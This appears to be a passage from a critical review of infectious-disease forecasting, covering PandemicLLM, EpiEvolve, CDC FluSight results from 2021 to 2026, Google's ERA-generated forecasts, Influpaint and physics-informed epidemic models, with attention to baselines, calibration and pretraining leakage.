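The Hub now collects forecasts of hospital admissions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026) gives three examples of its top individual models: a classical autoregressive model, a model made of decision trees and one based on epidemic equations. None is a neural network, but without knowing how many neural networks competed, we can't tell whether they did badly or few teams used them.

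None of these studies makes a fair comparison between a neural network and a mechanistic model for Delta or Omicron. In a fair comparison, both models would forecast the same target in the same weeks, using the same data available at the time, and both would be refitted every week. The comparison would also include a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, and would score all three separately for the weeks in which transmission or severity changed.

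## PandemicLLM: a language model tested on later variants

When a new variant appears, health agencies publish reports on how contagious and how severe it seems to be, often before it has much effect on hospital admissions. Most forecasting models can't use these reports because their inputs must be numbers. PandemicLLM can process the text because it is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word.

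In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested PandemicLLM on all 50 US states over 19 months. Their 2024 preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, describes the method and a shorter, 16-week test. The PandemicLLM figures below come from the preprint.

### From data to a prompt

For each state and week, the team writes a prompt of about 300 words, the text to which the language model responds:

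| Data | Form in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Population, health-system scores | The state's rank in words, such as "higher than the national average" |
| 2020 presidential vote | Whether the state voted mainly for Democrats or for Republicans |
| School closures, limits on gatherings, face coverings and other policies | Current strictness and any change since the previous week |
| Weekly series such as cases and vaccinations | A one-sentence summary by ChatGPT |
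| Variants | Infectiousness, severity and resistance to immunity according to official reports, plus the trend in the variant's share of samples |

Language models handle long numbers poorly because they split them into fragments. Du and colleagues therefore passed the series of hospital admissions through a GRU, a type of recurrent network, which compresses it into a list of numbers that takes the place of one word in the prompt. The language model is Meta's Llama 2. The team left its main layers unchanged and trained only the GRU and the layers that turn words into numbers and back.

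PandemicLLM predicts one of five categories, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase". To find the correct category one week ahead, the team takes next week's admissions per 100,000 people and subtracts a three-week average of past admissions. A difference of more than 3 is a substantial increase, 1 to 3 is a moderate increase, and −1 to 1 is stable. The limits for decreases mirror these. For forecasts three weeks ahead, the limits are 1.5 and 4.5.

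Under this definition, part of the answer is known in advance. Suppose a state had 8, 10 and 15 admissions per 100,000 in the last three weeks, an average of 11. If next week's figure is also 15, it is 4 above that average, so the correct answer is "substantial increase" even though admissions have stopped rising.

### The test in autumn 2022

Du and colleagues used data from January 2021 to September 2022 to train the model and choose its settings, and tested it on the following 16 weeks. They tried three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. One of the baselines, PrevTrend, sets every state's probability of being in a category to the share of states that were in that category in the latest week. If 30 of the 50 states were stable, it gives each state a 60% chance of being stable.

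| Model | Accuracy, 1 week | Accuracy, 3 weeks | Brier score, 1 week | Brier score, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion | 55.4% | 45.4% | 0.668 | 0.739 |
| PandemicLLM, 13 billion | 56.0% | 46.4% | 0.634 | 0.695 |
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion | 57.1% | 48.6% | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| GRU alone | 46.8% | 37.8% | 0.667 | 0.745 |
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 34.3% | 0.660 | 0.761 |

The preprint reports a relative gain in accuracy of 20% or more, which corresponds to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points.

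The model's probabilities were less impressive. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 20% for every category scores 0.80. One week ahead, PrevTrend had a better Brier score than two of the three versions of PandemicLLM. But all three versions beat the other models on a related score that treats near misses as smaller errors.

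PandemicLLM was also overconfident. When the 13-billion-parameter version gave a category a probability of at least 85%, it was right 73% of the time one week ahead and 64% of the time three weeks ahead. Du and colleagues present these figures as a strength because accuracy rises with confidence. The probabilities are therefore useful for ranking forecasts by reliability, but a hospital should not treat them as the actual chance that a forecast is right.

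It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model, because the four competing machine-learning models received only numerical series, without the policies or the variant reports. A GRU that also received the variant shares and policy levels as numbers would have been a better comparison.

### The claim to adapt to new variants

Du and colleagues claim that PandemicLLM can adapt to a new variant without retraining. Their example is BQ.1, a descendant of the Omicron variant BA.5. BQ.1 began to spread widely in the United States in October 2022 and was dominant by December. The World Health Organization described its properties on 27 October, and the prompts include that information starting the same week.

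The name BQ.1 is new to the trained model, but a plausible explanation is that its prompts share phrases such as "growth advantage" with those about earlier variants. If admissions rose after those earlier reports, the model can apply the same relation to BQ.1. A more contagious variant might then be only a covariate shift for this model, although it is a concept shift for a model that receives only case counts.

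In three-week forecasts, the variant information reduced the 13-billion-parameter version's weighted squared error by 28.2% on average and raised its confidence by 20.1%. The improvement was clearest while BQ.1 was replacing BA.5. This suggests the variant information helped, but the evidence comes from one variant in one autumn. BQ.1 was also closely related to variants in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a change as large as the one from Delta to Omicron.

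The 19-month test in the 2025 article covers more changes. Technology Networks' *AI Model Offers New Approach to Infectious Disease Forecasting* describes the test as retrospective and reports that PandemicLLM beat the models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, particularly when the epidemic was changing, but gives no figures.

### A longer test with a fixed model

Lu, Zeng and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *EpiEvolve* (June 2026). They rebuilt PandemicLLM with a newer language model, Qwen3-14B, and trained it on data up to 31 May 2021. They then had it make 4,050 forecasts, one per state per week for all 50 states over the 81 weeks from 7 June 2021 to 19 December 2022. The test covers the Delta wave and four Omicron variants.

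Lu and colleagues compared this fixed model with several ways of updating it, including EpiEvolve, their own method, which leaves the weights unchanged but adds a memory of past errors to the prompt. The table gives the share of correct categories:

| Method | Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.587 | 0.713 | 0.642 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.561 | 5 weeks |
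| Periodic fine-tuning | 0.587 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.460 | 0.490 | 0.566 | 5 weeks |
| Memory of past cases only | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.663 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.591 | 4 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.563 | 0.582 | 0.629 | 2 weeks |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 0.393 | 0.458 | 0.469 | 0.139 | 0.165 | 0.325 | – |

The fixed model's accuracy fell to 0.431 under BA.5 even though its prompts included reports on the new variants. This counts against a general claim that variant reports let a model adapt without retraining. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new data, raised average accuracy by only half a percentage point. EpiEvolve raised it by 6.8 points, with the largest gains under BA.5 and BQ.1, at about 13 points each.

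### How EpiEvolve's memory works

Each week, the system goes through the following steps:

1. It describes each state's recent trend, dominant variant, vaccination rate and policies in a prompt.
2. It searches its memory for the eight most similar past cases, from any state. Each case includes the old forecast, the actual outcome and a one-sentence lesson.
3. It adds any stored rules whose conditions match the current situation.
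4. The language model forecasts a category for every state before any of that week's outcomes are available.
5. Once the outcomes arrive, a language model compares them with the forecasts, writes a new lesson for each state and proposes a rule.
6. Every four weeks, the system condenses the recent lessons into rules and records how often each rule has been right.

The search halves the similarity score of any case from an earlier regime and leaves the scores of current-regime cases unchanged. A case from an earlier regime with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.45 and ranks below a current-regime case with a similarity of 0.6.

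The paper gives the example of Florida in the week of 13 June 2022, when BA.5 was taking over. The state's trend had been stable in four of the previous five weeks, and the model without memory forecast "stable". The memory supplied one case from neighbouring Georgia, where admissions had risen the week before, and one from Florida in December 2021, when admissions rose after BA.1 emerged. A matching rule predicted a moderate increase when a variant was emerging, at least two recent weeks had been stable and the vaccination rate was below 75%. With this information, the model correctly forecast a moderate increase. The rule had been right in 71% of 14 weeks, and this result raised its accuracy to 73% of 15 weeks.

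#### The two drift triggers

The system has to decide for itself when a new regime has begun. Either of two triggers is enough:

- **Forecast errors.** The system measures errors in steps between categories, so a forecast of "stable" before a substantial increase is off by two. It averages them over all states and compares the result with the training period. If the usual average was 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the trigger fires above 0.7, two standard deviations higher.
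- **A new dominant variant.** The trigger fires when public surveillance data name a different dominant variant from the week before.

After either trigger, the system starts a new regime, gives less weight to older cases and rules, and immediately condenses the latest lessons. During the test, the variant trigger fired four times and the error trigger three times. One error trigger came in week 51, in late May 2022, about two weeks before the BA.5 regime began in the paper's example. The two signals can therefore complement each other, although the error trigger can only fire after forecasts have failed.

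Without the triggers, accuracy was 0.612 instead of 0.629, and the recovery lag was three weeks instead of two. Most of EpiEvolve's gain therefore comes from the memory. Looking up past cases accounts for 3.0 of the 6.8 points, the written lessons for 1.3, and the rules for 2.5.

The recovery lag is a weaker measure than its name suggests. It counts the weeks until a method first reaches its own average accuracy in the new regime, which Lu and colleagues calculate from the fourth week after the change. For the fixed model under BA.5, "recovery" meant reaching an accuracy of about 0.43, far below its 0.642 under BA.2. The lag is also averaged over only four transitions. With 50 states, chance alone shifts a single week's accuracy by about seven points, which can make a method reach its average early.

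### Was the model outdated, or were the later weeks harder?

The fixed model did better under BA.1 than under Delta, even though Omicron's arrival was the largest change in the test. This is probably because the categories depend on absolute changes in admissions. In a huge wave, most states are clearly rising or falling, so their categories are easy to predict, while in a flatter period many states are close to a boundary between categories. Part of the drop from 0.713 to 0.431 may therefore reflect weeks that were harder to predict rather than an outdated model.

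A persistence baseline would help separate the two explanations, but the main table doesn't include one. It would be easy to calculate by assuming that next week's admissions equal this week's and looking up the resulting category. Most of the Forecast Hub's case models failed to beat such a baseline at the state level.

The preprint's results for autumn 2022 can serve as a substitute, since they use the same categories and overlap with the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods. PrevTrend was right 47.1% of the time one week ahead, slightly more often than the rebuilt model under either variant. The original PandemicLLM, trained on data up to September 2022, reached 55% to 57%, about the same as EpiEvolve. The comparison is rough because the weeks and the language models differ, but it suggests that training on recent data may help about as much as the memory does, and that the small gain from fine-tuning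 may be due to how Lu and colleagues did it.

They also had an interest in the result, since they were proposing a rival to the model they rebuilt. If they used Du and colleagues' dataset, which starts in January 2021, their rebuilt model had only about five months of training data, whereas the preprint used 20 months for training and choosing settings. EpiEvolve's default settings were the best of those they tried. If they chose them by their results on the test weeks, EpiEvolve's score of 0.629 is slightly too high, although the worst alternative still reached 0.612.

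#### The Forecast Hub ensemble

The ensemble's low accuracy is a poor measure of its quality as a forecast. The ensemble predicts the number of admissions as 23 quantiles, not a category. Lu and colleagues assigned each quantile to a category and took the most common one, which can produce an extreme category even when the ensemble's median is "stable". Suppose the ensemble's forecast is normally distributed around no change, with a standard deviation of 5 admissions per 100,000. Seven quantiles then fall under "substantial increase", seven under "substantial decrease" and only three under each of the other categories, so the converted forecast is a substantial increase or decrease.

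This may be why its accuracy under BA.5 was 0.139, worse than the 0.2 expected from picking one of five categories at random.

#### What the categories leave out

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. If admissions rise substantially, forecasts of "moderate increase" and "substantial decrease" count as equally wrong. Lu and colleagues report squared errors, which account for how far a forecast is from the outcome, for versions of EpiEvolve but not for the fixed model or the ensemble.

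Even a correct category can be too vague for planning. In a state of 10 million people, "substantial increase" means that weekly admissions exceed the recent average by more than 300. Increases of 400 and 4,000 both fall in this category, but hospitals would need very different numbers of beds and staff to handle them.

### Leakage through the pretraining text

The language models in PandemicLLM and EpiEvolve are pretrained on large collections of text before they receive any epidemic data. If that text includes articles written after the test period, a model could reproduce the outcome it learned from them instead of forecasting it.

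*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes this problem in finance, where models learn from articles that report both an event and the market's reaction. A model could similarly have learned the course of the summer BA.5 wave from an article written after it. Lu and colleagues kept later outcomes out of the prompts, but that doesn't remove information already in the model's weights.

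The risk is greater for EpiEvolve than for the preprint. The preprint's test began in September 2022, which Meta gives as the end of Llama 2's pretraining data. Qwen3 came out in 2025, more than two years after the last week of EpiEvolve's test, and each prompt names the state and the date.

It's hard to say how much this affected the results. The fixed model's accuracy was 0.431 under BA.5, so it did not simply recall the right answers, and every method that used Qwen3 could have benefited from any leakage. Leakage could still have favoured EpiEvolve if the added cases and lessons helped the model use information from its training data.

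Evidence from finance is mixed. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with strict yearly cutoffs and found that models whose training data covered the outcome period had a statistically significant advantage. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) found that later training data changed forecasts of stock returns but generally made them less accurate.

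One way to check would be to give the model only a state and a date and ask for the trend. If it did clearly better than a guess based on the time of year, it would have to be using outcomes memorized from its training data. Another way would be to repeat the test with a language model whose pretraining ended before June 2021, such as one of the early-cutoff models in *DatedGPT*.

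## FluSight: live influenza forecasts, 2021–2026

Forecasts filed in advance rule out the kind of leakage that may have helped EpiEvolve, because a model's data cannot include outcomes that have not happened yet. The CDC has collected such forecasts through its influenza contest, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was hardly any influenza. The seasons since 2020–21 have differed widely in timing and size.

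### How the contest works

Before the pandemic, teams forecast the ILI rate. Since 2021–22 they have forecast weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, in each state and nationally. Mathis and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the pandemic had made the ILI rate harder to interpret. The new target avoids much of this problem, but it had almost no historical data because most hospitals didn't have to report influenza admissions until February 2022.

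In 2023–24, teams submitted their forecasts on Wednesdays. For example, a forecast made on 6 December 2023 used admissions data up to 2 December and covered the four weeks ending 9, 16, 23 and 30 December. The CDC compares every entry with a persistence baseline and combines the entries into a median ensemble, as in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

### An improvement that was only relative

Mathis and colleagues report that six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The totals of 23 and 18 include the baseline itself and the ensemble. Of the teams' own models, five of 21 beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 did in the second.

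The forecasts themselves had not become more accurate. The ensemble's mean WIS rose from 13.9 to 51.7, while the baseline's rose from 17.0 to 67.7. Much of that increase reflects the larger epidemic, since weekly admissions peaked at 26,600 in early December 2022. But the ensemble's coverage, which doesn't automatically change with the size of an epidemic, also fell:

| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
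|---|---|---|
| One week ahead, whole season | 89% | 86% |
| One week ahead, worst week | 75% | 29% |
| Four weeks ahead, whole season | 83% | 78% |
| Four weeks ahead, worst week | 62% | 15% |

Persistence does badly when admissions climb steeply, so a steep season makes the baseline easier to beat.

In 2022–23, the 95% intervals for one-week-ahead forecasts had 86% coverage over the season, but coverage fell to a low of 29% in one week in late November, during the steep national rise. That week, admissions fell outside the interval in about 37 of the 52 jurisdictions. The misses came together because influenza was rising in many states at once, and the season-wide figure does not show this clustering.

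### How Flusion made up for a short record

The 2023–24 season was moderate, and its timing and intensity were within the range of seasons before the pandemic. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, and the baseline beat only nine. Only Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts, did better than the ensemble.

At the start of that season, the hospital series contained only one winter with a typical influenza pattern, so Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Flusion*) added two older data sources. FluSurv-NET records influenza admissions per 100,000 people in the areas around selected hospitals. ILI+ is the ILI rate multiplied by the share of influenza tests that are positive. If 5% of doctor visits are for ILI and 20% of tests are positive, ILI+ is 1%.

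The team then put the three sources on a common scale:

1. They converted hospital admissions to a rate per 100,000 people.
2. They took the fourth root of every value, which turns a 16-fold difference into a twofold one.
3. For each place and source, they divided by a high value (the 95th percentile) and subtracted the mean.

After these steps, a rise in ILI+ ten years ago could serve as a training example for a rise in hospital admissions now. The older sources only added training examples. To forecast admissions in Ohio, Flusion's models used only Ohio's recent admissions, its population, the time of year and similar basic facts.

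Flusion averages the forecasts of a Bayesian autoregressive model and two gradient-boosting models, none of which is a neural network. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The tree models forecast the change since the latest report, which would also have helped the neural networks in Ontario. One of them doesn't receive the current level of admissions, because Ray and colleagues thought the level might distort its forecasts in an unusually large or small season. They removed parts of the system one at a time and found that training the trees on data from several sources and many places mattered most.

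Ray and colleagues left the seasons affected by the 2009 pandemic and by COVID-19 out of the training data, so Flusion was trained on ordinary winters. The winter in which it won was also ordinary, but it still forecast one unfamiliar pattern poorly. In New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, admissions peaked around Christmas and again in late February or early March. Both Flusion and the ensemble typically forecast a continued decline as the second peak approached.

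The ensemble's 50% interval also missed the national rise in November and the fall in January. These misses matter because they came at the season's two main turns, though two misses by a 50% interval would normally mean little. Coverage was lowest for the week ending 30 December, when national admissions peaked.

### The severe season of 2024–25

The CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* classes the next winter as high severity, with an estimated 710,000 hospitalisations and 45,000 deaths. The cumulative hospitalisation rate was the highest since 2010–11, according to CIDRAP's *US data highlight severity of 2024-25 flu season*, and the weekly rate peaked at 13.5 per 100,000 in early February.

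Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the CMU-TimeSeries model, reviewed the season's forecasts. PSI-PROF had the best mean WIS on the public dashboard, 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8. Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. In the forecasts Delphi examined, its own models and the successful models from other teams predicted the downturn far too early.

The group's review suggests this happened because the season was higher and longer than earlier ones, and a model that relied on past seasons kept up during the rise but became less accurate afterwards. There were also few seasons to learn from. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, group members Shemetov and Weber (2025) count effectively two usable seasons of hospital data, because they excluded the first two as anomalous.

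Delphi also found that errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. The group defines the peak as the period from the first to the last week with at least half of a state's maximum admissions. Because WIS grows with the counts, the larger errors in this period are weaker evidence of failure than the premature downturns, which are errors of direction.

Some of the error came from first reports of admissions, which are often incomplete. When Delphi reran one of its models with the revised figures, the model scored about 20% better.

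### Google's entry and the program that wrote it

Google began submitting influenza forecasts in November 2025. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports that, according to the CDC, Google's model was the most accurate of 39 in the 2025–26 season. In Google's own account, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) also claim that its forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for influenza, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV.

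Google's result has less independent confirmation than Flusion's, which the CDC's own evaluation names as the winner. Nicholas Reich produces the public influenza leaderboard, and Google Research (2026) discloses that he is also a consultant on Google's project. He is one of Flusion's authors too. His role makes a second evaluation desirable, but it is not a reason to disbelieve the result, because teams file their forecasts before the outcomes are known and anyone with the files can recalculate the scores.

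ERA is the tool that produced the forecasting code. A researcher gives it a problem and a way to score solutions. Gemini, Google's language model, writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. A tree search then selects which programs to develop further, so a promising idea can lead to several variants and a poor one can be dropped. Dorfman and Brenner say ERA searches through thousands of options.

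*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes how this worked in a retrospective test on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25. For every forecasting period, the team ran a new search and chose the program that did best on the preceding six weeks. The forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 hub's ensemble. A new search can replace a program that no longer works. But at a turning point, the preceding six weeks all predate the turn, so the search may choose a program that extends the old trend. If the influenza entry uses the same schedule, it has this weakness too.

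The language model is a neural network, but the program it writes to make the forecasts could be of any type. Google's two posts don't specify whether the influenza program contains a neural network. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) lists the entry as Google_SAI-FluEns, a name that suggests an ensemble.

### Finding the neural networks

The CDC's model categories are little help in identifying neural networks. In 2023–24, the CDC assigned them largely by searching the teams' descriptions for keywords. It classed models as artificial intelligence or machine learning based on "neural" and "lstm", but also on "random forest" and "Bayesian". In the evaluation of the two earlier seasons, the "statistical" category included Influpaint, a deep network, and GT-FluFNP, which appears from its name to be related to EpiFNP.

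Influpaint has the better-documented record of the two. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes the model, which represents a season as an image, with weeks along one side, states along the other and admissions as brightness. Its diffusion network learns to turn random noise into plausible seasons by removing the noise in small steps. To make a forecast, it keeps the observed weeks fixed and fills in the rest of the image. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible seasons.

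The network needs many seasons to learn from, and Lemaitre and Lessler had only 20 from surveillance. They added 1,240 simulated seasons and repeated the real ones until the real ones made up 30% of the training set. In retrospective tests, the total WIS (lower is better) was 9% higher with real seasons alone than with this mix, and 12% higher with simulated seasons alone.

These are the live results for both models:

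| Model | Season | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-FluFNP | 2021–22 | 1.03 | 39% |
| GT-FluFNP | 2022–23 | 0.81 | 56% |
| Influpaint | 2022–23 | 1.05 | 40% |
| Influpaint | 2023–24 | 1.10 | 29% |
| Influpaint | 2024–25 | 0.71 | 15% |

Lemaitre and Lessler report that Influpaint ranked first of 36 models in 2024–25 on absolute WIS, but only 11th on relative WIS. If all the models had forecast the same targets, the usual pairwise method would rank them in the same order on both scores. Influpaint probably missed some of the harder targets, since a model needed to submit only 70% of the forecasts to be ranked. The 11th place is therefore the fairer result. That is still good for a deep network in a severe season, but its 90% intervals were far too narrow and contained only 53% of outcomes. A hospital that planned for the upper end would often have run short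 of beds.

In a retrospective test, the finished version of Influpaint would have come fifth of 33 in 2023–24, when the live entry came 24th of 27 on absolute WIS. Lemaitre and Lessler improved the model after that season, and the test used revised counts that forecasters didn't have at the time.

Neither network had the best relative WIS in any of these seasons. The top models were the statistical CMU-TimeSeries in 2021–22, the mechanistic MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH in 2022–23 and Flusion in 2023–24. These model types can overlap. Reich Lab's *GLEAM_AI Flu Forecasting Model* describes another FluSight entry as a deep network trained to mimic MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH. A network trained this way reproduces the mechanistic model's assumptions as well as its skill.

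### Ten seasons of results by model type

Hines, Mathis and colleagues, a group that includes members of the CDC's FluSight team, reviewed ten seasons of forecasts in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (June 2026). They found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the six seasons up to 2019–20, when the target was the ILI rate. There was no consistent difference in the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when the target was hospital admissions.

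Better methods may partly explain why machine learning appears to have caught up, but the forecast target also changed. Statistical models that had benefited from many years of ILI data lost that advantage when every model had to start again with one or two seasons of data. Hines and colleagues also used a different score for each period, and four seasons give little chance of detecting a modest difference between model types.

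Two other patterns were more consistent. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, and teams tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part, although this association was statistically significant in only four seasons. Teams may improve their models with experience, but those with poor results may also drop out. Either way, differences between model types partly reflect how long the teams using them have taken part.

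Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University has entered the contest for more than a decade. In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective*, he says that his current model was the top individual approach in two of the last three years. This seems to conflict with the first-place finishes of Flusion and Google, unless he means single models only. Flusion is an ensemble, and Google's entry seems to be one too. Fox's model builds on three regularities: seasonal viruses return at about the same time each year, neighbouring states have similar epidemics, and seasons are usually large or small everywhere at once.

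### What a season's average hides

A season's score is an average over roughly 30 weeks. When scores use the raw counts, the weeks around the peak affect the average most because their counts are largest. The CDC now takes the logarithm of the counts before scoring, so forecasting 100 admissions when there are 200 receives about the same penalty as forecasting 1,000 when there are 2,000. This gives the onset more weight and the peak less.

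The choice of scale can greatly change a model's rank. In 2022–23 the mechanistic model JHU_IDD-CovidSP came last of 18 on the ordinary scale, with a relative WIS of 1.88. On the logarithmic scale, the same forecasts had a relative WIS of 0.82, which would have placed the model sixth. Some very large absolute errors probably account for the poor score on the ordinary scale, and these errors matter most to a hospital planning beds.

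Google's first-place ranking is also based on scores on the logarithmic scale. It shows that the forecasts were proportionally accurate over the whole season, but Google's posts give no separate scores for the onset or the peak, so it is unclear whether the forecasts predicted either one.

Influenza rose very quickly in the 2025–26 season. In CDC laboratory data, the share of tests positive for influenza went from 9% to 32% in the three weeks to 27 December. Hospitalisations peaked that week at 13.3 per 100,000, according to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. The peak was almost as high as the year before but came more than a month earlier. The viruses had also changed. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* (2026) reports that the predominant strains were antigenically drifted, meaning that existing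 antibodies recognise them less well.

The 2025–26 season as a whole, however, was not very unusual. The CDC classed it as moderate. Slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) rank its cumulative hospitalisation rate third among recent seasons, although the rate for ages 5 to 17 was the highest on record. Google's entry was therefore tested on a fast rise and a high peak, but in a season less disrupted than those of the pandemic.

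### The early start of 2026–27

The current season's timing is even more unusual. By 17 October 2026, the cumulative hospitalisation rate was 2.1 per 100,000, ten times the rate a year earlier and twice the rate in 2022–23, the next highest (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Researchers have linked the early start to a single mutation in the H1N1 virus that may help it evade some existing immunity.

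This could combine both kinds of shift. High admissions in October are an unfamiliar input for models that use the time of year, as Flusion's tree models and Fox's model do. If the mutation also lets the virus spread more easily than past strains did from the same starting level, the relation between recent and future admissions has changed too. Fox wants to add data on influenza variants to his model, which might help with that change.

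Hospitals admitted 13,682 influenza patients in the week ending 21 November, 17% more than the week before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. FluSight's forecast for the week ending 12 December ranged from 10,900 to 41,400 admissions. If growth stayed at 17% a week, there would be about 21,700 that week. The lower end of the forecast would mean a total fall of a fifth over the three weeks, and the upper end would mean growth of about 45% a week.

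The forecast therefore allows for either an early peak or a much faster rise. This caution is sensible after the narrow misses of earlier seasons, but a hospital would have to prepare for anything from slightly fewer patients to three times as many. The CDC still rated the season's severity as low at the end of November, and an early start does not necessarily lead to a higher peak.

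## Adding epidemic equations and pretraining on other diseases

When a season starts as early as that of 2026–27, a forecasting model has hardly any similar examples to learn from. Researchers have tried to make up for such gaps by building epidemic equations into a neural network, so that it does not have to learn from scratch how infection spreads, or by training it on simulated outbreaks and other diseases before it forecasts the disease of interest. Both approaches have produced good results, but the four studies in this section tested their models only on simulated or past epidemics, not live.

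### How an equation enters the loss

Ordinary training shrinks only the gap between a network's output and the data, known as the loss. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) adds a penalty for breaking known equations. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, write its loss as

```
loss = data error + α × equation error
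```

where α sets how much the equations count relative to the data.

An SIR model of a town of 1,000 people might have β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per day. The network receives a date and returns the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. If it returns 800 susceptible and 100 infected people for day 30, then according to the SIR equations the number of infected people should grow by 0.5 × 800 × 100 / 1,000 − 0.25 × 100 = 15 a day. The computer also calculates the slope of the network's curve for infected people on day 30. If the curve rises by 20 a day, the gap is 5, which adds 5² = 25 to the equation error.

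The computer can calculate this error for any date, including dates after the last observation, so the penalty shapes the forecast as well as the fit. A curve that keeps rising in a straight line after most people have recovered may match the past data, but it has a large equation error. This addresses the failure of ordinary networks outside their training range. (AutoODE, the mechanistic model in the simulation study, solves its equations directly and needs no such penalty.)

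But the equation error for future dates also depends on β. If the model treats β as constant, the penalty pulls the forecast towards the old transmission rate, even when a lockdown or a new variant has changed it.

### Four designs that failed

*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* lists combinations that look reasonable but forecast poorly. Several use a neural ODE, a network that learns how fast a system changes at each moment. The tests also use the SIRS model, which extends SIR by letting recovered people lose immunity and become susceptible again at rate δ.

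| Design | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without epidemic equations | Near-exact fit to the training period | Forecasts of a simulated SIR epidemic, even with S, I and R all observed |
| Neural ODE trained to run both forwards and backwards in time | Consistency with nearby observations | Forecasts of the same kind of epidemic |
| Network with a physics-informed loss | Simulated SIR epidemic with only I observed | Simulated SIRS epidemic with only I observed |
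| SIRS equations with rates supplied by a network | Simulated SIRS epidemic with only I observed | Real influenza-like illness over several waves |

The designs further down the table rely more on epidemic equations and work on harder problems, but even the last one fails on real data. This is mainly because surveillance records only infections, and the equations allow too many explanations for them.

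Suppose the recovery rate, γ, is 0.2 a day. If the transmission rate, β, is 0.5 a day and 60% of people are susceptible, each infected person causes 0.3 new infections a day, and the epidemic grows by 10% a day. It grows at the same rate if β is 0.4 and 75% are susceptible. In the SIR model, the first epidemic peaks after another 20% of the population has caught the disease, and the second after another 25%. Both satisfy the equations, so penalising a network for violating them cannot identify the right one. Waning immunity adds another unknown, because nobody observes the rate at which people become susceptible again.

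The paper illustrates each failure with one or two example forecasts, which show that the failures can happen but not how often.

### EpiNode

The paper's remedy, EpiNode, gives the network an explicit description of how the epidemic has been changing:

1. It splits the past infection counts into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder.
2. It extends all three into the future. The trend continues as a straight line, the last seasonal cycle repeats, and the remainder stays at its average.
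3. Three neural ODEs, one for each part, produce a combined estimate of β, γ and δ for every week, within preset limits.
4. The SIRS equations calculate the infections that follow from these rates.

The team tested EpiNode on weekly influenza-like illness in the United States from July 2022 to July 2025. The model trained on the first 70% of the weeks and predicted the remaining 30% in a single forecast. By a rough count, the forecast period includes the whole severe 2024–25 season. In Region 4, a group of southeastern states, EpiNode's RMSE was 0.0093, compared with 0.0209 for the next best model. On average it also put the peak in the right week, whereas ARIMA and four ODE-based networks put it 28 weeks too late.

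EpiNode underestimated the height of the peak by 0.018, about twice its RMSE. TimeMixer++, a general forecasting network without epidemic equations, missed the height by only 0.004 and the timing by one week, although its overall error was larger than EpiNode's.

The comparison favours EpiNode in two ways. The team searched for the best decomposition settings on each dataset, while the abstract describes the strongest competitors as "default-configured". The comparison also lacks a seasonal baseline that repeats the previous year. EpiNode receives a repeated seasonal cycle as an input, so without that baseline it is unclear how much the networks and equations add to the seasonal cycle.

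Step 2 is also where EpiNode would have to adapt to new conditions, but it assumes that the old ones continue. The simulated epidemics with varying rates do not test this assumption, because the rates follow a regular cycle, so the future resembles the past. The regional forecasts are a better test. In Regions 7 and 10, the size of the peak changed abruptly from earlier seasons, and EpiNode underestimated the surge, which the paper attributes to a pronounced distribution shift. The paper's headline result comes from Region 4, where the seasons were more regular.

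The equations do not have to match the epidemic exactly. EpiNode's SIRS equations have no exposed group, yet it had the lowest error on simulated epidemics that included one (0.0041, against 0.0111 for the next best model). Its adjustable rates can apparently make up for the missing group. But the true rates were constant in those simulations, so the result does not show whether EpiNode can handle a change during the forecast.

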